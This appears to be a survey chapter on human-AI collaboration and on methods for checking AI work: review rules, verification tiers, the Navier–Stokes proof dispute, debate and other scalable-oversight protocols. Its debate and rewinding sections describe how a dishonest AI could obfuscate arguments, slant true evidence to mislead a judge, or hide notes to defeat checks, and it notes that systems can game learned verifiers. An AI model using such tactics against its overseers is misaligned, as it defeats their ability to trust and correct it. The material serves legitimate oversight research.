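*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation interested only in performance would therefore, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

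When people chose between fixed options, a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27), but when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = 0.19). The gain in creative tasks was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

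Giving a person the final decision helps only if they can tell when to overrule the AI. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. This makes giving a person the final decision a less promising way to oversee a more capable system.

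Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

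In the newer review, combinations of people and AI did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result is only an association, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the newer review. An auditing agent from another developer agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but human checks were small.

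Both reviews can compare performance only on tasks that someone can score, and the comparison with the better of the person and the AI requires a task that each can attempt alone. Lackenby's proof fits neither condition well. The figures also leave out reasons other than accuracy for involving a person, such as a law that requires a human decision.

### When should an agent ask?

If people and AI handle different parts of the work, the agent needs a rule for when to stop and consult someone. A simple one is to ask when the expected loss that a review would prevent exceeds the cost of asking:

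probability of an error × loss from the error × share of errors the review catches > cost of the review

If a step has a 2% chance of causing a £200,000 error and a £500 review catches 60% of such errors, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × £200,000 × 0.6 = £2,400, so it is worth paying for. If the chance of an error were below about 0.42%, the review would cost more than it saved.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) shows how an agent might learn a rule of this kind. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, and the person either trusts the agent or oversees it. The person can correct or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Both lose points for questions, reviews and unsafe actions.

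In one simulation, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and researchers then put lava in its way. The penalty was 50 points for stepping in lava and 0.1 points each for a question and a review. Ignoring delays and later steps, the combined 0.2-point penalty for a question and its review was worthwhile if they lowered the chance of stepping in lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. The simulated overseer had information on which moves were safe but not on where the agent was going. The rate of unsafe moves still fell from about 15% to zero, with the two sides intervening about 28% of the time.

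A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an instruction left out something important, such as the amount of a trade. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. But the "human" was also a language model, and the researchers had marked the risky steps and assigned each a probability of harm. The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate when researchers have already identified the risks.

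Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward. The result then follows almost by definition, because whatever raises the agent's reward raises the person's too. The hard part is writing a reward that includes everything the person cares about, which the call-centre company failed to do. The person in this game also cannot overrule an agent that decides not to ask, so a real system would need technical permissions that block certain actions unless the person consents.

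In a later model, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the agent knows more about what its actions will lead to, and the person knows more about how to value the outcomes. A question from the agent may therefore itself reveal that the agent has found a reason for caution.

The simple rule fails when nobody knows the error rate, as is usual with an open-ended problem. If the chance of an error in the example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the review prevents an expected loss of between £120 and £6,000, so the rule doesn't determine whether the £500 review is worthwhile. The review pays for itself if it has more than a 0.25% chance of finding an error (500 ÷ 200,000). Even if the cases were independent and much alike, an organisation would need about 1,200 consecutive reviews that found no error to be 95% confident that the chance was lower.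 No ministry commissions that many comparable memoranda, so it is safer to ask by default and to relax that default only for routine steps that build up a record.

Irreversible harm causes a different problem. The rule treats a 2% chance of losing £200,000 as the same as a certain loss of £4,000. That is reasonable for an organisation that makes many such decisions and can absorb the occasional loss, but later successes do not make up for a patient's death. Overman and Bayati's alternative rules out any plan with a chance of an unsafe action, then chooses the remaining plan that needs the least oversight. It works only if a safe plan exists and someone can list the unsafe actions.

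Asking for a review may not be enough either. A review that catches 60% of errors reduces a 2% risk to 0.8%, which could still be far too high if the ministry is about to close emergency departments across the country. The ministry would do better to try the change in one region first, where it can reopen a department if the agent's forecast is wrong.

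## How can an answer nobody knew beforehand be checked?

A new theorem or drug target has no answer key, but people can still test it. A program can verify every step of a proof, a laboratory can run an experiment, and a specialist can read the argument. How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on the kind of check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank eight kinds of check on a verification ladder. They ask whether passing a check means the claim is true (soundness) and whether a system could pass without being right.

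| Tier | Check | Typical use | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A formal proof that a program verifies | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not match the question |
| II | Tests that run the result | Writing code | The tests may miss some cases, or a wrong method may give the right number |
| III | A physical experiment or simulator | Self-driving laboratories | The explanation may be wrong, or the result may not hold outside the range tested |
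| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews | The sources may be real but not support the conclusion |
| V | An indirect or learned measure of quality | Systems that repeatedly revise their own work | The system may raise its score without improving the work |
| VI | A human expert's judgment | People working with AI | The system may mislead the expert |
| VII | Agreement between agents, or activity logs | Groups of agents | The agents may share the same error |
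| VIII | A model's own opinion | AI systems that grade AI output | The model may favour its own work |

At Tier I, someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. At Tier II, someone runs a program and checks whether it returns the expected output. Passing is strong evidence, but only for the inputs tested. At Tier VIII, a language model grades an answer that it or a similar model wrote. Even strong models agree only roughly with human graders, and they tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves.

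Ding and colleagues rank checks by how independent they are of the system under test. They place human experts surprisingly low, below Tier V, because a persuasive system can mislead an expert. That placement is hard to defend, since a learned verifier at Tier V is itself a model, and the system under test can learn to produce answers it accepts whether or not they are correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that any single learned verifier is open to attack, so developers have to reinforce it or combine several. A careful specialist may well be the safer check for an unfamiliar argument.

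Some scientific models also output confidence scores. A model that predicts a protein's structure, for example, gives a score for each part of the structure. These scores are useful, but they are the model's estimates of its own reliability, based on the examples in its training data. If a protein is unlike those examples, the model can give a wrong structure a high score. Ding and colleagues therefore rank such scores well below an executable test, although both are automatic.

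Most of the AI research systems in their survey rely heavily on Tiers IV to VIII. For some questions nothing stronger is available in time. An agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial can cite its evidence, and a reviewer can confirm that the evidence exists, but no one can compare the prediction with the outcome until the trial has ended.

### One result, several checks

The ladder ranks checks rather than systems, because a single result usually contains several claims. In Ding and colleagues' example of chip design, an agent writes code that describes a circuit. A test program then compares the circuit's behaviour with reference solutions that the agent cannot see, which is a Tier II check. Simulation does not score every quality of the physical layout, so the developers may use a model that interprets images to assess the rest, which is a Tier VIII check.

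Developers may make other claims about the same design. An estimate of how much power the chip uses depends on a simulator (Tier III), and a claim that nobody has published a similar design depends on a literature search (Tier IV). If the developers then announce that the chip "passed verification", a buyer may assume that the strongest check covered every claim. Ding and colleagues find that this problem recurs in AI research, where a well-tested claim makes an untested one beside it seem more credible.

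The ministry's memorandum on hospital waiting times can be divided in the same way. Tests can show that the agent's code calculates averages correctly, and a reader can compare the quoted figures with their sources. The recommendation depends on expert judgment, unless the ministry tries the measure in one region first. The memorandum should state which check supports each claim, since a single grade for the whole document would hide how the checks differ.

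### Experiments and expert judgment

An experiment is a strong check because its outcome does not depend on how confident or persuasive the AI system is, but it is only as good as its measurements. In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that this self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials had made dozens of compounds. Critics later disputed how it had identified the phases of its products, meaning the particular arrangements of their atoms. Because two solids with the same ingredients can be different materials if their phases differ, the dispute was about whether A-Lab had made the compounds its developers reported.

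Ding and colleagues describe how a laboratory can assign the wrong phase and record a success when its instrument cannot detect the feature that separates two candidate phases. More automation does not help, because a robot will repeat the same measurement. Somebody has to choose a different instrument or send samples to another laboratory.

Experiments also show what happened more directly than they show why. An agent can run a correct protocol, get a real measurement and attach an explanation that the experiment did not test. For instance, a drug may have the expected effect on cells, but through a different mechanism from the one the agent proposed.

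When an experiment is impossible or too expensive, experts usually judge the answer instead. Ding and colleagues cite two studies by Si and colleagues that show the limits of such judgments about new ideas. In the first, expert reviewers rated research ideas from an AI agent as more novel than those from human experts, without knowing who had written each one. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from both groups and found that high novelty ratings were a poor guide to which ideas worked.

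An expert's check also depends on what the expert can see. In a study by Wang and Wang that Ding and colleagues describe, people supervised a coding agent by looking only at what its program displayed. The agent never completed a full task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same visible error. When the feedback also drew on the code, the agent began to make progress again.

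Researchers who have already worked on a question are especially well placed to judge an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. They then asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. The study does show that agents can produce working code alongside research that a specialist would not accept.

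### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check an AI system's research only if its developers publish enough material. Ding and colleagues searched for work published between 2023 and June 2026 on agents that carry out research, and added a few older systems for comparison. They screened 125 records, found 35 that met their definition and read 26 in full. Two of those were studies or position papers, which left 24 systems that someone could run.

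| What the developers disclosed | Systems (out of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point at which a person contributes | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How they selected the results they reported | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, and an execution trace records the steps the system took. Without either, a reviewer who runs the published code may get a different result and be unable to tell whether the original was typical or lucky. The reviewer also needs to know the selection policy, because the best result of a hundred attempts is more likely to be lucky than a good result from a single attempt.

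One person classified all the systems from the full text of each paper. A second person independently classified ten of them on four of the more subjective questions, but read only the abstracts. The two agreed in 90% of cases about which materials the developers had released, but in only 60% about novelty checks and selection policies and 50% about the level of autonomy. Abstracts often omit these details, so some of the disagreement may come from what the second person didn't read. Even so, the figure for code is more reliable than the figure for novelty checks, and Ding and colleagues ask readers to treat the less certain figures as indications of direction.

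The sample is also small, so each system accounts for about four percentage points. Leaving out the older systems raises the share that released seeds or traces only from 38% to 41%. Ding and colleagues did not try to run the published code, so the 83% of systems that released code may include some whose code does not work. Developers may also have checked for novelty without reporting it.

Nine of the systems used their results to decide what to do next. In seven, an internal score or an automated reviewer triggered the next step. For an eighth, the developers claimed such a loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials platform from 2020 that predates agents built on language models, used physical measurements to choose the next experiment. ChatBattery tested a battery material in the laboratory, but only as a final check on the candidate it had already chosen.

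### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known use of a Tier I check on AI research concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time. Such a breakdown is called a singularity, or blowup. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found one.

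OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that separate groups of agents received different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof. About 100 agents first spent around 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The staff also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

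The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. By comparison, Huxiu's *AI平均3小时完成一个数学证明，科研进入大通胀时代？* (2026) notes that the formal verification of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than a decade. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes computation would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

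Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the agents' approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, which they called layers, into a single flow with a singularity. A smooth outside force drives each layer, but the combined force need not be smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the remaining task was to build a similar sequence whose combined force was smooth.

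Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had been working on the same approach with help from both companies' AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations. They published it about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, after OpenAI had heard of their progress. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that anyone could check their Lean code, while OpenAI first described its result to reporters on a call, before releasing the proof.

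The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI knew of Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach. OpenAI acknowledges that it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and says its own Euler result is a different one, without a force. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI, or perhaps its agents, knew far more about the pair's approach than the company has admitted. He also says OpenAI offered to include him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge.

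OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, or used specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Verifying a proof in Lean cannot settle this dispute, because it shows that the theorem holds but not where the idea came from. An investigator would need the agents' logs and the model's training records, which OpenAI controls.

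### What a Lean check guarantees

A result like this has four parts: the original question, a formal statement of it in Lean, the Lean proof, and the paper that people read. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the question, and that the argument in the paper matches the Lean proof.

Small differences in a formal statement can change its meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because that system has no negative numbers. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without noticing this may prove an easier theorem than the one they intended. Lean will accept the proof because it is valid for the statement as written.

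The Navier–Stokes problem shows that even the original question can be ambiguous. The Clay Institute listed four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the prize problem. OpenAI proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave out the force because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), written after OpenAI's announcement, still looks for a singularity without an outside force. OpenAI therefore answered the question as the institute had written it, but the version many mathematicians had in mind remains open.

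Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examined whether the written proof matches the Lean proof. They begin with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the Lean proof had passed could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

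Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches between OpenAI's paper and the Lean proof. One step in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. In another step, which limits the effect of pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof does not show the paper's argument to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

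Such mismatches arise because a model translating a written proof into Lean revises its draft until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the original argument. If the written proof contains an error, the model can produce an accepted proof only by departing from it.

Huxiu quotes Valerio Capraro, an academic in Milan, as saying it was unclear whether the mismatches invalidate the whole proof. They do not invalidate the Lean proof, which does not depend on the paper. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true. The risk is to mathematicians who build on an intermediate result from the paper, since Lean may have verified only a weaker version of it.

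Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but a mathematician can still compare one short formal statement with one question.

### What people learn from a correct proof

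Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof was wrong. The Lean code had compiled as expected, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. But he said that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much". It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place supports the argument in another. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

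This matters because the answer has little direct use. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity in the equations does not change how engineers design an aircraft. Buckmaster told NPR that mathematicians had hoped to understand the equations more deeply, which might lead to better models of turbulence and lift. A proof that nobody can follow provides the answer without that understanding.

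On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter of protest. Hindustan Times gives its title as "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The medallists argued that solving problems is a means to other ends, including understanding concepts, developing theories and training new mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the letter, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together but had become a "scrappy, messy battle".

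Other mathematicians welcome the results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by Huxiu, sees no reason to ask companies to keep answers secret from people who want to know them. His view is partly compatible with the medallists', because a published proof can be rewritten and explained later. But specialists must spend time doing this, and a company that publishes first is not obliged to provide that time.

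On 21 September OpenAI responded by announcing the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' letter. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work in mathematics.

About a week before OpenAI's next release, the group published guidelines that drew on comments from hundreds of mathematicians. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not to turn discoveries into marketing. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help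 it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. The group can therefore influence how OpenAI presents its discoveries but has no power over which problems the company's models work on.

### The October release

OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved the problem in 63% of these results and solved special cases in another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model attempted.

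Reports of how many have a Lean proof differ because some count manuscripts and others count results. Huxiu counts 162 manuscripts with a Lean proof of the main result, or 22% of the 722. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. The totals are close, but the percentages differ because there are almost twice as many manuscripts as results, and a result can have a Lean proof even if some of its manuscripts do not. On either count, more than half of the release had no complete Lean proof.

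As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Comparing a statement with its problem is usually far less work than reading the whole proof. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the function, so a specialist could compare it with the published claim fairly quickly. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

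Human readers have to check the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof, and there are too few readers for hundreds of papers, many of them longer than 100 pages. Within three days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, which left 719. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because most of the others had hardly been read.

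Some results also depend on others in the same release. A 62-page manuscript addresses whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results that nobody has confirmed, so a reader has to check all three before trusting it.

OpenAI also claimed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Lean cannot check either claim. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten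 results, while Huxiu had reported a day earlier that OpenAI had released no prompts.

The three-hour average covers only the results OpenAI kept. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI has not published the computing time for each problem and has acknowledged that some results may have taken several attempts.

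## Can AI help people check what they cannot check alone?

Mathematicians cannot read hundreds of long AI-written proofs, and most fields have no tool like Lean to do part of the checking. AI systems might help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker systems supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods assume that the AI's help is easier to check than the original work. For example, if a second model flags a possible crash on empty files in a 2,000-line program, a reviewer can run the program on an empty file without reading all the code.

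A second model can miss faults in a program, so when it reports none, the reviewer can't tell whether the program is sound. Finding faults can also be harder than doing the work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could write correct programs for the same problems.

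### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, where the code calls a library of ready-made functions. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

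A human judge can now look up the version and decide which system is right without understanding the rest of the change. Developers would reward the winner during training so that both systems learn to make claims that hold up to such checks.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so one may detect that its opponent is wrong but be unable to show where.

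### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a standard test to learn quickly that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then divide any range the honest debater challenges into ten more.

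This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which has also appeared in debate experiments. A debater is unlikely to find the flaw by guessing. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, three levels deep, and only one subclaim at the bottom is false, picking at random will find it in about one debate in 1,000.

A 2024 version of debate avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out its whole argument in a form that people can check. For the software change, this would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. The debate would then lose its main advantage, which was that it could focus on a few disputed points.

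Prover-estimator debate still zooms in on smaller claims, but only one debater, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator loses whatever points the prover gains.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns more, on average, the closer this probability is to its own answer.
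2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides its argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
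5. At the last level, a person judges a claim simple enough to check directly. The prover gains or loses points according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still put the chance that all ten are true near zero. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same tactic one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

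### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subquestion in its argument correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a constant that should be small.

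Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the prover concludes that most studies support it. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and all are equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is at least 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

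The method protects against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. If the only available argument for an answer is unstable, the method rejects it even when the answer is right, because it cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one. This rule is cautious, but it could exclude a lot of useful work.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs one using the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator without those answers.

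Even then, the guarantee covers average results over many questions, not the verdict in any single debate, and it assumes the human judgments at the last level are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability wrongly.

Another objection is that debate assumes one of the two systems is truthful, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. If both systems defended the same wrong answer, the judge would never hear the case against it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would reply that training rewards the estimator for exposing a false claim, but this helps only if the training succeeds.

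Guan and colleagues use a single AI system instead. The overseer saves the system's state partway through its work, asks about one detail, restores the saved state and asks about another. The system cannot remember the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its answers to keep a false story consistent. The method fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the overseer does not restore. It also applies only to precisely specified computations that consult an outside source, such as a person or a database, and whose result would still hold if a small share of that source's answers were wrong.

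In a preliminary test, a program that recognises handwritten digits replaced the human judge. The overseer consulted this program about 76 times, while repeating the largest computation would have taken about 67 million consultations. The method saved time only for computations with more than about seven million consultations, and a ministry's policy memorandum is not a computation of this kind.

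### True arguments can still mislead

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict by honest means can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can choose true evidence that points that way. The judge then reaches the correct verdict on the bridge but also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

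In their mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can successfully challenge only a report that is clearly inaccurate. The debater can therefore tilt every report slightly without losing. The tilts barely affect the verdict, but the information they carry about the other question builds up over the rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent challenge a tilt that persists over many reports, though this gives the judge more work.

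The result is purely theoretical. It measures how much the record of the debate reveals about the other question, not whether a human judge would notice or believe it. But the concern is realistic in policy, where officials often reuse evidence from one decision in the next. A debate about whether a measure would shorten hospital waiting times could contain only true statements and still leave the minister blaming nurses for the delays.

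### When each expert knows only one field

Debate relies on a judge who can settle the last disputed point. When a problem spans several fields, there may be no one who can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a more limited judgment that specialists can often give. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

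Suppose an AI system diagnoses faults in water-treatment plants, and every fault has one of four causes: chemical dosing, pumps, power supply or control software. For each fault, the operator picks one of four specialists at random and asks whether the cause lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the operator knows the correct answer. Otherwise, the operator rules out that cause and records whether the AI had chosen it.

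The operator can estimate the AI's accuracy from the "no" answers alone. Let K be the number of options, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of these cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out option. When the AI is right, it cannot have chosen that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them. The two therefore match with probability 1/(K − 1), which gives:

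q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and q = 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of how often the AI avoids the ruled-out option, which gives the same result.

An answer that rules out one option carries less information than a correct answer, so the operator needs more of them. If there are four options and the AI's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 correct answers has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9 points for an estimate from 100 ruled-out options. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out options, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many if there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20% of the time. The operator can reduce the number needed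 by combining the estimates from both kinds of answer and giving more weight to the more precise one.

Yin and colleagues first tested the formula on standard multiple-choice exams for AI. They used 300 ruled-out options in each run, or 120 for GPQA, and averaged the results of three runs. The last column shows the accuracy they measured with all the available correct answers.

| Examination | Estimate from ruled-out options (± standard deviation between runs) | Accuracy from all correct answers |
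|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 77.0% ± 12.5 | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% ± 1.5 | 92.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.2% ± 3.8 | 59.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 48.4% ± 10.8 | 44.2% |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 80.4% ± 2.8 | 83.9% |

The averages are fairly close, but single runs could be far off. In a harder test, the AI used financial reports to assign Japanese companies to one of 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 10.8% based on ruled-out options and 19.4% based on a smaller number of correct answers. On a larger set of 3,269 reports, the estimates were 26.6% and 21.7%. The formula predicts this much noise when there are many options and the AI is usually wrong. The two estimates were much closer, at 68.8% and 70.4%, when the AI sorted medical abstracts by type of disease.

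Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out options to guide two programs that search for better AI agent designs. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. Yin and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the candidate designs and reported whichever worked better, which may make the result look somewhat better than it should.

No specialist took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options by computer from the known answers, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real experts can rule out options reliably. Suppose specialists wrongly say "no" to one in ten faults that do lie in their field, regardless of what the AI chose. An AI that is really right 70% of the time would then appear to be right about 64% of the time.

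The estimate of the AI's accuracy could be too high if specialists ruled out whichever option was most obviously wrong, because the AI would rarely have chosen it either. If the AI chose that option 2% of the time (q = 0.02), the estimate would be 94%, whatever the true accuracy. The operator therefore has to choose the specialist at random and ask only about that person's field.

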